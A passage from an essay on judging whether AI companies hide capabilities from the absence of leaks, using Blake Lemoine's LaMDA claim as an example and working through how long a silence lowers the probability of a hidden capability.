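In the last row, a leak that nobody believes counts as silence. Hagen argues that confessions and leaks often fail to convince people, partly because so many are false. Employees of AI companies are even harder to believe because the companies and their admirers constantly make extravagant claims. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, told The Washington Post that LaMDA, a chatbot the company had announced but not released, was sentient. He published a long conversation with it as evidence. Google and most experts rejected the claim, and Google later fired him. But the conversation also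 showed how fluently an unreleased model could talk, about five months before ChatGPT surprised the public with the same ability.

The length of the silence also matters. If q is 30% for one year and the risk of a leak stays constant, six months without a leak lowers the probability of a hidden capability from 20% to 12%, and three years lowers it to 0.7%. If q is 80%, three years lowers it only to 11%. These figures assume that the capability existed throughout, so silence is weak evidence against a breakthrough made last month, even at a company with careless employees.
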